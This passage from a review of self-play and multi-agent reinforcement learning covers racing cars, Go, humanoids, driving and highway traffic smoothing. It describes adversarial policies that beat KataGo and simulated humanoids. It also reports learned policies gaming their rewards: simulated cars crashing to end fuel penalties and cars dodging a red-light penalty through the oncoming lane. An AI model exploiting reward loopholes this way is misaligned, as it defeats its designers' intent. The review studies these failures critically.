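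### Miniature cars and humanoid soccer

Werner, Seyde and colleagues, in *Dynamic Multi-Team Racing* (2023), tested competitive training with 1/10-scale cars in teams of two. A high-level policy chose a target position on the track every two seconds, and a second policy steered towards it. In training, the cars raced against scripted cars that followed a set path and against earlier copies of their own policies. On the real track, motion capture supplied the cars' positions, and the researchers capped speed at 3.5 m/s.

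The team drove 20 real races against each of two opponents, many more than in the drone comparisons. It won over 70% of races against a conventional planner that predicts the other cars' movements and searches for a good path, and over 80% against learned policies without joint team training. Blocking manoeuvres transferred to the real cars, much as obstruction did with the craft robots described earlier.

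The learned team's wins came with more collisions. Against the planner, its cars averaged 1.0 collisions each per race, compared with 0.25 for each of the planner's cars. The team learned to bump rivals out of the way, and the training reward penalized collisions only lightly compared with the reward for leading. Bumping is a sensible strategy in a race where cars have protective bars, but it would be useless for a forklift.

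The cars with learned policies also reacted to opponents that were not affecting the race, sometimes swerving well away from the racing line. Werner and colleagues found that this reaction was stronger on real cars, where delays and physics-model errors added to it. It resembles the failure of the competitive drone policy, though the cars usually kept driving.

The most recent claim about robot soccer comes from the company Skild AI, whose *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026) describes a humanoid policy that started from the company's general robot model and learned soccer in simulation by playing against recent versions of itself. After 140 simulated years, Skild AI loaded the policy onto a real humanoid and released a video of a match. The company reports dribbling, shielding the ball and tackling, none of which it had rewarded directly.

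Skild AI's evidence from hardware is a video of a soccer match. The company does not report the number of matches, the win rate, the number of falls or a comparison with a policy trained alone. The video is evidence that a skill learned by self-play can work on a humanoid at least once, but not that the skill is robust. The company says it is extending the method to everyday tasks, but its post contains no results for them.

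### Opponents trained to find a weakness

None of these racing studies trained an opponent specifically to defeat the finished policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did so in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated humanoids that had learned sports by self-play. They froze a trained policy, the "victim", and trained a new opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The opponent can affect the victim only by moving its own body. It can observe how the victim responds but has no access to the victim's sensors or network weights.

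Freezing the victim's policy makes the attack comparatively easy, because the attacker then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The attackers trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victims.

In one game, a runner must get past a blocker. A normal blocker trained by self-play stopped the runner in 47% of games. The attacker stopped it in 86%, without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over as well.

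The researchers then replaced the runner's observation of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. This "blindfolded" runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, so the attack had worked through what the runner observed rather than by physical force. Against a normal blocker, the blindfolded runner lost 78% of its games, compared with 47% without the blindfold. Observing an opponent improves performance against familiar opponents but gives unfamiliar ones a way to interfere.

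Strange behaviour alone was not enough to cause this failure. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games against the same runner. The runner was therefore robust to some new opponents but had very poor worst-case robustness, which a test with a few odd opponents would have missed.

Fine-tuning the victim against the attacker protected it from that attacker, but repeating the procedure produced a new attacker that beat it. Unlike the first, the new attacker physically interfered with the victim, which led Gleave and colleagues to suggest that several rounds might offer wider protection.

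These simulated humanoids may not have been very good. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo should have been hard to beat, because the equilibrium guarantee described earlier applies to Go and idealized versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium.

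The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, and the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule. They then repeated the training and found a second attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, the attacker surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late. Trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, the attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

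KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, yet most amateur players can beat the attacker, so a ranking by average strength does not predict who wins each pairing. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and, without computer assistance, used it to defeat several Go programs.

### How far later defences worked in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Since nobody can check every possible opponent, they asked how much computing it takes to train a winning attacker and whether more search time helps the defender. Both are practical substitutes for measuring W.

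KataGo's developer had already added the first defence, which starts a small share of self-play games from positions that contain rings. Networks trained this way defended well against the original attacker. A new attacker still won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, using a different trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. This attack was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. But an attacker using a larger ring won 56% of games against a stronger network from May 2024, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

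The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computing as the final defender, won 42% of games against it when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move and 4% when it examined 4,096. The defence made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness.

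For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack, so the old network type was not the main cause of the weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues later combined the two types in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). Starting from positions with rings, their network lost 23.91% of games to the original attacker, compared with 70.44% for a conventional one. They did not train a new attacker against it, and both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play. The result shows better resistance to a known attack, which Tseng and colleagues had also found fairly easy to achieve.

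In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defence experiments, KataGo's developer gives the most plausible explanation for the weakness. Rings rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from, and what it learns about ordinary groups of stones does not transfer well to rings. Ring positions also have a huge number of variations, and each attacker needs to find only one that works.

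The same could happen with drones or delivery robots, because competent partners rarely produce the odd situations that an attacker looks for. League play may reduce the problem by adding variety. Tseng and colleagues suggested that methods that maintain a population of strategies are a promising defence, but did not test one.

### Testing for worst cases on shared ground

For machines that share space, W as defined above is too strict to be useful. A driver determined to ram another car will often succeed whatever the other car does, so almost every driving policy has a terrible worst case. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly for this reason. A better measure considers only a set S of opponents whose behaviour a competent machine could survive:

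W_S(π) = min over ρ in S of J(π, ρ).

The self-driving company Waabi's asymmetric self-play, described earlier, enforces a similar condition by requiring its teacher to show that each collision was avoidable. Choosing S is the hard part, because a narrow S can leave out the strange but harmless-looking behaviour that defeated the simulated humanoids, while the policy may learn to swerve unnecessarily if S is too wide.

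Such a test looks feasible for the league-play drones. Researchers could freeze the policy, train an attacker in the same simulator to make the policy's drone crash without crashing its own, and then fly the most successful attacks on real drones. If the attacker needed the same share of computing as in the humanoid and Go experiments, its training would take one to four hours, compared with 27 hours for the original policy on the same graphics card. The flights would show whether the weakness also exists in real drones, since an attack that relies on a simulator error may fail outside the simulator.

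## Self-play for driving on roads

The largest experiments in multi-agent training concern road driving, and almost all have stayed in simulation. In the best known, Gigaflow, a team at Apple trained a driving policy without any human driving data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy beat specialist planners on three benchmarks and drove over 3 million km between incidents. Other teams have since matched or slightly exceeded its benchmark scores, but there is much less evidence from real vehicles.

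### How Gigaflow trains a driver

Gigaflow starts from eight synthetic maps with a total of 136 km of drivable lanes. Stretching, shearing and mirroring turn these into 128 variants. Each simulated world contains up to 150 road users, which start at random positions and drive to random destinations. Merges and traffic jams arise without being scripted, because many vehicles need the same piece of road. Eight graphics cards run 38,400 worlds at once. A full training run takes under ten days and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving.

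A single policy controls every moving road user, from pedestrian-sized agents 80 cm long to 7-metre trucks. It has three million parameters. The usual figure of six million includes the critic, which is not used for driving. The policy's object list covers only the 20 nearest road users and omits their destinations and driving styles.

If all the agents had the same rewards, they would all drive alike. Gigaflow therefore draws new reward weights for each agent at the start of an episode and gives the policy its own agent's weights as an input. The penalty for a collision, for example, is

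R_collision = −(α + 0.1v),

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. Reaching a waypoint earns 1. At 10 m/s, a crash costs an agent with α = 0 as much as one waypoint is worth, and an agent with α = 3 four times as much. The first agent takes risks that the second has to learn to survive. Up to 5% of agents also fail to see other vehicles from time to time, and up to 10% occasionally brake hard for no reason. The learning algorithm ignores these agents' own experience, so the policy learns to cope with such drivers without learning to imitate them.

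Small design choices can have large effects on what the policy learns. Gigaflow discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 every 0.3 seconds, so a 60-second wait at a red light would reduce the value of an agent's later rewards by about 18%, which might make running the light worthwhile. A 10-second wait reduces it by only 3%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore capped red lights at 10 seconds during training, and they report that the policy still waits at the longer lights in benchmarks.

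Most simulated driving is uneventful and teaches the policy little. Gigaflow deals with this by advantage filtering. The advantage, A, estimates how much better or worse an action turned out than the critic expected. The algorithm discards a step if

|A| < 0.01 × A_max,

where A_max is a running average of the largest advantage in each batch. This removes about 80% of the steps and raises the training rate from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. It also seems to improve the driving. In shorter training runs, the policy trained without filtering levelled off at a much lower score in CARLA and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

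### Results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on three benchmarks without further training. In CARLA, the car drives routes of 1 to 3 km with hand-designed hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built around Waymo's driving recordings, start from real street scenes. Their scenarios last 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres.

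| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier score | Surrounding cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, three sets of routes | 93, 99, 92 | 90, 94, 83 | Scripted, with triggered hazards |
| nuPlan, 1,118 scenarios | 93.8 | 92.2 | Intelligent Driver Model, along lane centres |
| Waymax, 44,097 scenarios | 99.16 | 94.3 | Intelligent Driver Model, along recorded paths |

All the scores run from 0 to 100. The researchers devised the Waymax score, which multiplies progress by the share of scenarios without a collision or a departure from the road. Gigaflow's training maps were variants of CARLA's, so the CARLA benchmark tested it with new traffic and vehicle physics but not with unfamiliar kinds of road. The maps in the other two benchmarks were entirely new to it.

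These are impressive results for one policy that had no human examples. However, the paper's claim that the policy drove "amidst human drivers" is too strong. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start where real cars were and then follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets their acceleration to

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)² ].

Here a is the acceleration limit, v the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to whatever is ahead and s* the desired gap. These cars respond only to what is ahead of them, and the pedestrians in nuPlan follow their recorded paths. A high score therefore shows that the policy can handle simulated traffic unlike its training partners, which is more than many self-play studies show, but it doesn't show that the policy can handle human traffic.

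A planner that outscores a human recording does not necessarily drive better than a human. In *TerraZero*, a later self-play study from the company Applied Intuition, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) replayed the recorded drivers' own paths on the same nuPlan benchmark and got a score of 82.05. A recording can lose points because the simulated cars around it move differently from the real ones and it cannot react to them. The recorded drivers also "collide" in 0.61% of Waymax scenarios, or about 270 times, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow, but Waymo's data are unlikely to contain 270 real crashes. nuPlan also ignores red-light violations and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise a planner's score.

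The researchers reviewed every collision in the last two benchmarks. They attributed nine of the 15 in nuPlan to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax, they attributed about 104 of the 187 collisions to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated traffic, such as swerving into the policy's car, and 78 to scenarios that began with a collision already under way. They judged only the other five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

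This review is useful, and the team released videos of the collisions, but the people who assigned the blame had also built the policy. If a different reviewer blamed the policy for a tenth of the 104 collisions with simulated traffic, the total of five avoidable collisions would roughly triple. The distance is also short. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 scenarios add up to less than 4,410 km. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is at least one every 880 km or so.

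### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a separate test, the policy drove for an average of over 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give human figures of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States as a whole and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. Gigaflow's distance is 3.6 times the first figure and about 120 times the second, but neither ratio is a meaningful measure of its safety relative to human drivers.

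The main reason is that each world in this test had 50 vehicles all driven by the same policy, with the collision penalty at its highest setting. The reckless agents that made training difficult were absent. Human drivers cover their 829,000 km among people who are tired, drunk or looking at a phone, and somebody else causes many of their crashes. The results on conventions and cross-play suggest that driving among uniformly careful copies of itself is close to the best case for any policy.

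The researchers also made the driving easier. They removed the random noise from the vehicles' controls, replaced the erratic traffic lights with CARLA's regular ones, and let the policy act 15 times a second instead of about three. They added 10 cm to each side of a vehicle's perceived size, which encourages it to leave more room. Every vehicle was at least 2 by 1.5 metres, so the test included no pedestrian-sized agents. The average speed works out at about 20 km/h, far slower than much of the driving that the human figures are based on.

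The definition of an incident, on the other hand, makes Gigaflow look worse relative to human drivers. Its figure counts any contact between vehicles and any departure from the road, while many minor human crashes are never reported to the police. The two human figures differ by a factor of 33, mostly because they count different crashes in different places. That difference is far larger than Gigaflow's apparent advantage over the average driver, which is a factor of 3.6. Because there are errors in both directions and most of them can't be estimated, the comparison cannot establish which driver is safer.

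The policy's measured incident rate depends strongly on the test. In Waymax, it had at least one avoidable collision every 880 km, over 3,000 times its incident rate in self-play. Difficult encounters are probably more frequent per kilometre in Waymax scenarios than in ordinary driving, so the Waymax figure can't be used to estimate a road crash rate either.

The 3 million km are better evidence for the paper's narrower claim that Gigaflow can simulate traffic for long periods without it breaking down. The researchers state that the work "has been conducted entirely in simulation" and that sim-to-real methods must come before any claims about the physical world. They also say that they largely left out perception.

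### What later systems reproduced

TerraZero addresses what Wu and colleagues see as gaps in Gigaflow's training. Gigaflow's maps all came from a small family of synthetic towns, and its scenes had no roadworks, crash sites or people crossing in the middle of a block. TerraZero takes road layouts, but not driving behaviour, from nuPlan, Waymo's recordings and CARLA. Alongside the road users that learn, it adds scripted obstacles and road users, including parked cars, clusters of crashed vehicles, construction zones, jaywalkers and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians also have different physics, whereas Gigaflow used one model for all of them.

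On nuPlan, TerraZero scored 94.19 and Gigaflow 93.8, but TerraZero had trained on nuPlan's maps, which Gigaflow had never seen. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 92.13 on the same test. The teacher in *DriveZero*, which learned mostly among recorded and rule-following cars, averaged 93.57 over several nuPlan test sets using a search over possible actions. A score in the low nineties therefore does not require self-play, and nuPlan no longer separates strong planners well.

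TerraZero's lead is much clearer on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and overtaking against oncoming traffic to nuPlan scenes. It scored 70.87 on the 80 official scenarios, against 63.66 for the best earlier planner and 42 for PDM-Closed. But scripted road users had created most of these situations in training, as Wu and colleagues point out. The result supports practising rare situations in simulation, but it is little evidence about how TerraZero would handle situations that nobody thought to include. It also doesn't separate the effect of self-play from that of the scripted scenes. In a larger set of 335 scenarios, TerraZero had more trouble making progress along the route, where it scored 67.1, than avoiding at-fault collisions, where it scored 95.5.

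A second version of TerraZero serves as simulated traffic. Without any human driving data, its vehicles scored 0.740 on Waymo's realism benchmark, almost the same as the 0.741 that Chang and colleagues achieved by keeping self-play close to a model of human driving. For pedestrians and cyclists, TerraZero scored 0.688 and their method scored 0.729, which suggests that human data help more with these road users than with vehicles.

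In late 2026, the car-parts supplier Valeo, the research group KE:SAI and New York University released an open version of this kind of system. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues) reports that its agents match the benchmark performance of Gigaflow, TerraZero and *DriveZero*, and that training needs one graphics card instead of eight. The simulator processes 10.5 million agent steps a second on eight cards, compared with 2.8 million for TerraZero, although the cards differ. OpenGigaflow trains only on CARLA maps. If its agents do match TerraZero's on nuPlan, realistic road layouts probably don't explain TerraZero's small lead. The release also lets outside researchers run the missing full-scale comparison between self-play and solitary training.

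Gigaflow's scores are hard to reproduce. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method at the University of Tartu, aiming eventually to drive a real car around the city. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. The driver that did better on most measures scored 29, 17 and 23 on the three sets of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow had scored 93, 99 and 92. Their network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. It trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, and never on a CARLA map. It collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, and much of the gap in scores came from leaving the route, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules.

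Some cars ran red lights by exploiting the simulator. It represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it, and these cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This behavior accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed. Most of the rest arose because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently.

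The tests of who gives way are more worrying for real traffic. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car that was supposed to yield to it from a side road, both driven by copies of the same policy. The cars never collided, but in 59% of encounters the car on the main road gave way. Removing the yield line from the policy's input changed the outcome only once. Self-play had evidently produced a convention unrelated to the one on the map. This convention works between copies, so a collision count would not reveal it, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

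The policy was also inconsistent at pedestrian crossings. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of tests, and in 15% it drove across in front of someone already walking. Chang and colleagues list this kind of divergence from human behaviour among the main challenges in putting self-play policies on real roads. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policy still collides and leaves the road too often for real use, and they have not yet deployed it.

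In a smaller result from Tartu, the policy made no meaningful progress when transferred to CARLA until its training included hidden variations of up to 10% in how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration. CARLA is only another simulator, so a policy trained without this variation would presumably do no better in a real car.

### What has reached real vehicles

The small Xiaomi fleet described earlier, whose planner learned partly by self-play, comes closest to a road test of this approach, but *DriveZero* gives no performance figures for the fleet. Rowe and colleagues tested their camera-based drivers only in simulation. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) mentions a research vehicle that the group "will use for real-world testing", so any road results for OpenGigaflow are still to come.

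The most ambitious commercial claim comes from PlusAI, which in March 2026 described how self-play contributes to SuperDrive, its automated driving system for heavy trucks. According to the company's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, SuperDrive builds on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving, then learns from difficult traffic that self-play agents create. Engineers can, for instance, instruct 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at once. PlusAI extended the method from city cars to large trucks and highways, where speeds vary more and drivers must prepare for exits much earlier.

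The truck runs SuperDrive, and the self-play agents serve mainly as its training partners. PlusAI says that SuperDrive learns from examples the agents generate, but also that it updates its own policy after each round of simulation. It is therefore unclear whether SuperDrive itself learns among other learning agents, as it must for the truck's performance to count as evidence about multi-agent training.

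PlusAI also states that the safety of SuperDrive's driving "is now moving beyond human capability". This may be true, but nothing in PlusAI's account supports it. The account gives no crash rate, no intervention rate and no comparison with a version trained without self-play, and it cites no independent evaluation. PlusAI argues that cooperative behaviour emerges from self-play because cooperation keeps everyone safer, but the Tartu cars also cooperated and still ignored the right of way.

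Even if PlusAI's trucks drove well on roads, it would be hard to credit the learned policy alone. SuperDrive proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails rejects those that fail collision checks or other constraints. A similar safety shield probably helped the miniature cars described earlier at least as much as their training method did. To separate the policy's contribution from that of Guardrails, PlusAI would have to report how often Guardrails rejects a plan and what the truck would otherwise have done.

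Waymo has driven far more on public roads, with over 200 million fully autonomous miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a simulator in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the company's car. Waymo uses the simulator to train its driving software by reinforcement learning, to test the software, and to discover rare events before they happen on a road. A separate program, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving both on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Like PlusAI, Waymo has an independent layer that checks every planned path. In describing the simulator, Waymo does not explain what controls the reacting traffic. Its road record therefore shows that software developed partly in simulation can work in routine operation, but it is not evidence about self-play.

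General Motors also uses simulation to study how people respond to features that let them take their eyes off the road. *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Vindicator, describes volunteers sitting in a real car surrounded by a projected world while instruments record their eye movements and signs of stress. These sessions test the driver as much as the car and are not used to train a policy.

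| | Purpose of the simulation | Does the driving policy learn among other learning agents? | Evidence from roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (*DriveZero*) | Training the planner | Partly | Small fleet, without performance figures |
| PlusAI | Generating difficult traffic for SuperDrive to learn from | Unclear | No results for the method |
| Waymo | Training, testing and finding rare events | Unclear | Over 200 million autonomous miles |
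| General Motors | Testing how people respond to driving features | No, the simulator trains no policy | Not relevant to training |

A company that advertises billions of simulated miles may be counting any of these activities. Miles spent testing a policy improve it only if someone uses the failures to revise it, and miles driven by simulated traffic do not train the car that the company sells.

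None of these companies or research groups reports a controlled road comparison, in which the same vehicles drive the same routes with a planner trained through self-play and with one trained without it. Xiaomi seems well placed to run one because its fleet's perception module is separate from the planner. Engineers could train a second planner on the same logs without self-play, load it into the same cars, and alternate between the two.

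## Traffic smoothing and traffic signals

Far more is public about traffic smoothing than about full driving. Traffic smoothing is a simpler task, in which a learned policy adjusts only a car's cruise control, while a person steers, to help the traffic behind it. In November 2022, researchers tried this with about 100 cars in the morning rush hour near Nashville, Tennessee. Learned traffic signals also aim to reduce congestion, but their agents, one at each junction, learn together.

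### How a wave forms and how one car can damp it

Dense traffic often slows to a crawl and speeds up again with no crash or roadworks ahead. One driver brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts a moment late and brakes slightly harder, and the disturbance grows from car to car. Cars keep joining the slow patch at the back and leaving it at the front, so it moves backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave. The repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel.

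If each car's drop in speed is 5% larger than that of the car ahead, a drop of 1 m/s grows to 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11 m/s after 50 cars, enough to stop traffic moving at 40 km/h. If one car in 25 is instead controlled so that its drop is only 30% of that of the car ahead, each group of 25 cars multiplies the drop by 1.05²⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.97, and the wave slowly dies out. With one controlled car in 50, each group of 50 multiplies the drop by 1.05⁴⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 3.3, so the wave still grows, though less than with no controlled cars. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out lane changes, but it shows how much can depend on the share of controlled cars.

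A car needs spare room ahead to absorb a stop-and-go wave. If the car in front slows from 15 to 5 m/s for ten seconds, it falls 100 metres behind where it would have been, so the next car can hold 15 m/s only if it started with 100 metres to spare. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the necessary gap can reach about 320 metres. In earlier field experiments, other drivers cut into large gaps, and impatient ones tailgated.

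The best-known demonstration used a circular track, where stop-and-go waves form without a bottleneck. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), one of about twenty cars switched to a hand-designed controller that held a steady speed whenever this was safe. Speed variance fell by 50–80% and fuel use by 20–40%. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports 43% lower fuel use and 98% fewer heavy braking events for experiments of this kind. Savings on a highway would probably be smaller. Ji and colleagues point out that the cars on the track all drove below 30 mph and met about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as in real traffic.

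### Training behind a recorded driver

CIRCLES, a consortium of universities and carmakers, ran the Nashville trial. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial's learned controller. The researchers recorded human driving with an instrumented car on a 14.5 km stretch of Interstate 24, then trained the controller mainly on 60 of these drives, totalling 8.8 hours. In the simulator, a lead car repeats a recorded drive and the learning car follows it. Simulated human drivers follow behind them, using the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following rule described earlier, with settings that make waves grow.

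Replaying recorded traffic causes fewer problems in traffic smoothing than at a junction, because drivers seldom react to the car behind them. The simulated cars that follow matter more, since most of the fuel saving comes from them. The more strongly their driving rule amplifies a wave, the more fuel smoothing can save.

Jang and colleagues trained the deployed policies as single agents, as the title of their 2025 journal article states. The Nashville trial therefore provides no evidence about multi-agent training, even though many cars on the road ran the same policy. The team had earlier trained several cars together in a simulation of a California freeway, where controlling 10% of the cars cut average fuel use by 25%, but it did not use that controller in Nashville.

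The deployed policy observes its own speed, its recent accelerations, the current cruise-control settings and a target speed from a central planner. It also receives a signal showing whether a car is within about 80 metres, but not that car's distance or speed, because the researchers wanted a controller that would work on nearly all their cars. It outputs a speed setting and one of three gap settings, equivalent to following distances of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The policy uses one network below 60 mph and another above. The low-speed network also receives the planner's targets for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 km ahead.

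The reward at each step is

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − (c₃/n) Σ Eᵢ − c₄I,

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v_target the planner's suggestion. Eᵢ is the rate at which car i burns fuel, summed over the learning car and the cars behind it, n cars in total. I equals 1 when the gap ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weights.

The researchers found this formula after several attempts. Their first version penalized only the car's own fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash because a crash ended the penalties. The crashes stopped in a later version that counted the fuel used by 24 following cars and had a longer planning horizon. Limits on the gap are still necessary because a car can save the most fuel by stopping.

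*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the central planner, which warns cars about waves beyond the range of their sensors. It combines commercial traffic data with speed reports that the trial cars send every second, smooths the result and sends each car a target speed over the mobile network. The commercial data cover stretches of about half a mile and are roughly three minutes old. The planner has to correct for this delay because waves typically move backwards at 15–20 km/h, or 750 metres to a kilometre in three minutes.

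Software keeps the policy's speed setting between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. The car's factory-fitted cruise control then uses its own sensors to keep a safe distance, and a person can take over at any time. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how safely the policy would drive without these safeguards.

### Savings in simulation

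Before the trial, the researchers tested the controllers in simulated traffic with 4% of the cars controlled. The table gives the results for the deployed combination of networks, with a range where two versions of the planner differed. The fuel savings are calculated from the miles per gallon that Jang and colleagues report.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel saved per mile | Change in traffic flow | Change in average speed |
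|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | 17–23% | +2 to +3% | −2% |
| Bottleneck | 3% | +15% | +9% |
| Free-flowing | None | +2% | Less than +1% |

The figure of about 20% thus applies to one simulated scenario. In another simulation, based on a recorded drive in congestion, fuel economy improved by 9.1%. The hand-designed alternatives saved 5–15% in the scenario with waves, less than the learned controller, but some slightly outperformed it at the bottleneck.

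Fuel savings can also come from slower driving. In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network cut fuel use by 25–29% but slowed traffic by 28–34%, so the researchers used a separate network above 60 mph.

### The trial on Interstate 24

The trial took place from November 14 to 18, 2022. The learned controller ran on 97 Nissan Rogues, and the fleet also included a few Toyotas and Cadillacs. The researchers trained 170 drivers, who circulated on two overlapping routes and used the controller on the westbound side, where the morning congestion is. Along 4.2 miles of the highway, 276 cameras recorded the traffic in every lane.

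The trial cars accounted for about 1% of the week's camera data, according to Jang and colleagues, although those data cover both directions and include times when few trial cars were on the road. In the simulations, 4% of the cars were controlled. Drivers in the trial had the controller active 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday, so the share of traffic under control was lower still.

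| Day | Main fleet | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 cars with ordinary cruise control | Delays and planner faults in five cars testing the learned controller |
| Tuesday | None | Bad weather |
| Wednesday | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | Planner offline for about 10 minutes; some locations gave the wrong direction of travel |
| Thursday | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | Planner slow or not responding |
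| Friday | 100 cars with the learned controller | None listed |

Many of these faults were in software and communications, which the traffic simulator did not represent. On Monday, for example, the test cars' speed setting jumped to 59 mph when they came to a full stop. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher use of the controller on Thursday partly to more reliable traffic information, but Jang and colleagues report that the planner's server often failed to respond that day.

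The trial has no proper baseline for how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the controllers. Jang and colleagues consider comparisons between days unreliable because traffic varies so much. They still compare Friday's speeds with Monday's and Tuesday's, although Tuesday had bad weather. Their main analysis instead compares vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active trial car, between 7 and 9 a.m. from Wednesday to Friday.

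Vehicles close behind a trial car had less varied speeds and burned less fuel than those further back. On Friday, one measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slow traffic was 29% lower within 300 metres of a trial car than at 300–600 metres. Successful smoothing would produce this pattern, and Jang and colleagues present it as a preliminary sign that the controllers worked.

But vehicles near a trial car were also slower on average, and fuel use was measured per second, so the lower rate doesn't establish a saving per kilometre. For example, a car that burns 0.6 grams of fuel a second at 10 m/s uses 60 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 0.8 grams a second at 15 m/s uses 53. Drivers also chose when to use the controller. If they used it more often in slow traffic, the vehicles behind them would have been slower anyway.

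Lee and colleagues describe one traffic wave on Wednesday that weakened as it passed two active trial cars, grew as it passed four inactive ones, and weakened again at several active ones. They also found an area of high fuel use where all the controllers were off, between 5 and 6.5 km along the recorded section, but that stretch includes a hill where fuel use was high in any case. They call the wave anecdotal evidence and confirm that the cars did not smooth out all the waves, which nobody had expected them to do at such a low share of traffic.

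A hand-designed controller also seems to have worked. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car running one during the trial reduced speed oscillations in dense traffic. No comparison on the road shows whether the learned controller did better.

In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), team member Benjamin Seibold predicted that such vehicles "will significantly reduce fuel consumption". The published evidence does not establish this. The consortium published its articles together in *IEEE Control Systems* in February 2025. One of them, *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, lists among its contributions a roadmap for large experiments in live traffic and the lessons learned, but no fuel saving. In their review of earlier work,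 Ji and colleagues list a 12–16% reduction for the field data. The trial had no proper baseline, so this figure cannot come from a comparison with the same traffic without the controllers.

A stronger trial would switch the controllers on and off on randomly chosen mornings. If fuel use per kilometre varied by 10% (one standard deviation) from one morning to the next and the controllers saved 3%, detecting the saving reliably would take about 175 mornings with the controllers on and 175 with them off. Adjusting for weather and traffic volume could reduce this number, but it is very unlikely that five days would be enough.

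### How much fuel smoothing could save

Ji and colleagues estimated the potential saving on the same highway using data from nine weeks of weekday mornings in 2024. They reconstructed over 500,000 car journeys from measured traffic speeds, then calculated a smoother version of each. The smoother journey had to start and end at the same times and places as the original, never get ahead of it, and never fall more than 0.1 miles (160 metres) behind it.

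For passenger cars, fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions fell by an average of 9.8–14.1%, depending on the lane. Limiting the gap to 32 metres still gave reductions of 6–11%. Heavy trucks saved more, at 26–32%, because accelerating a heavier vehicle takes more energy. These figures come from a calculation that assumes complete knowledge of the traffic ahead, which no controller on the road has.

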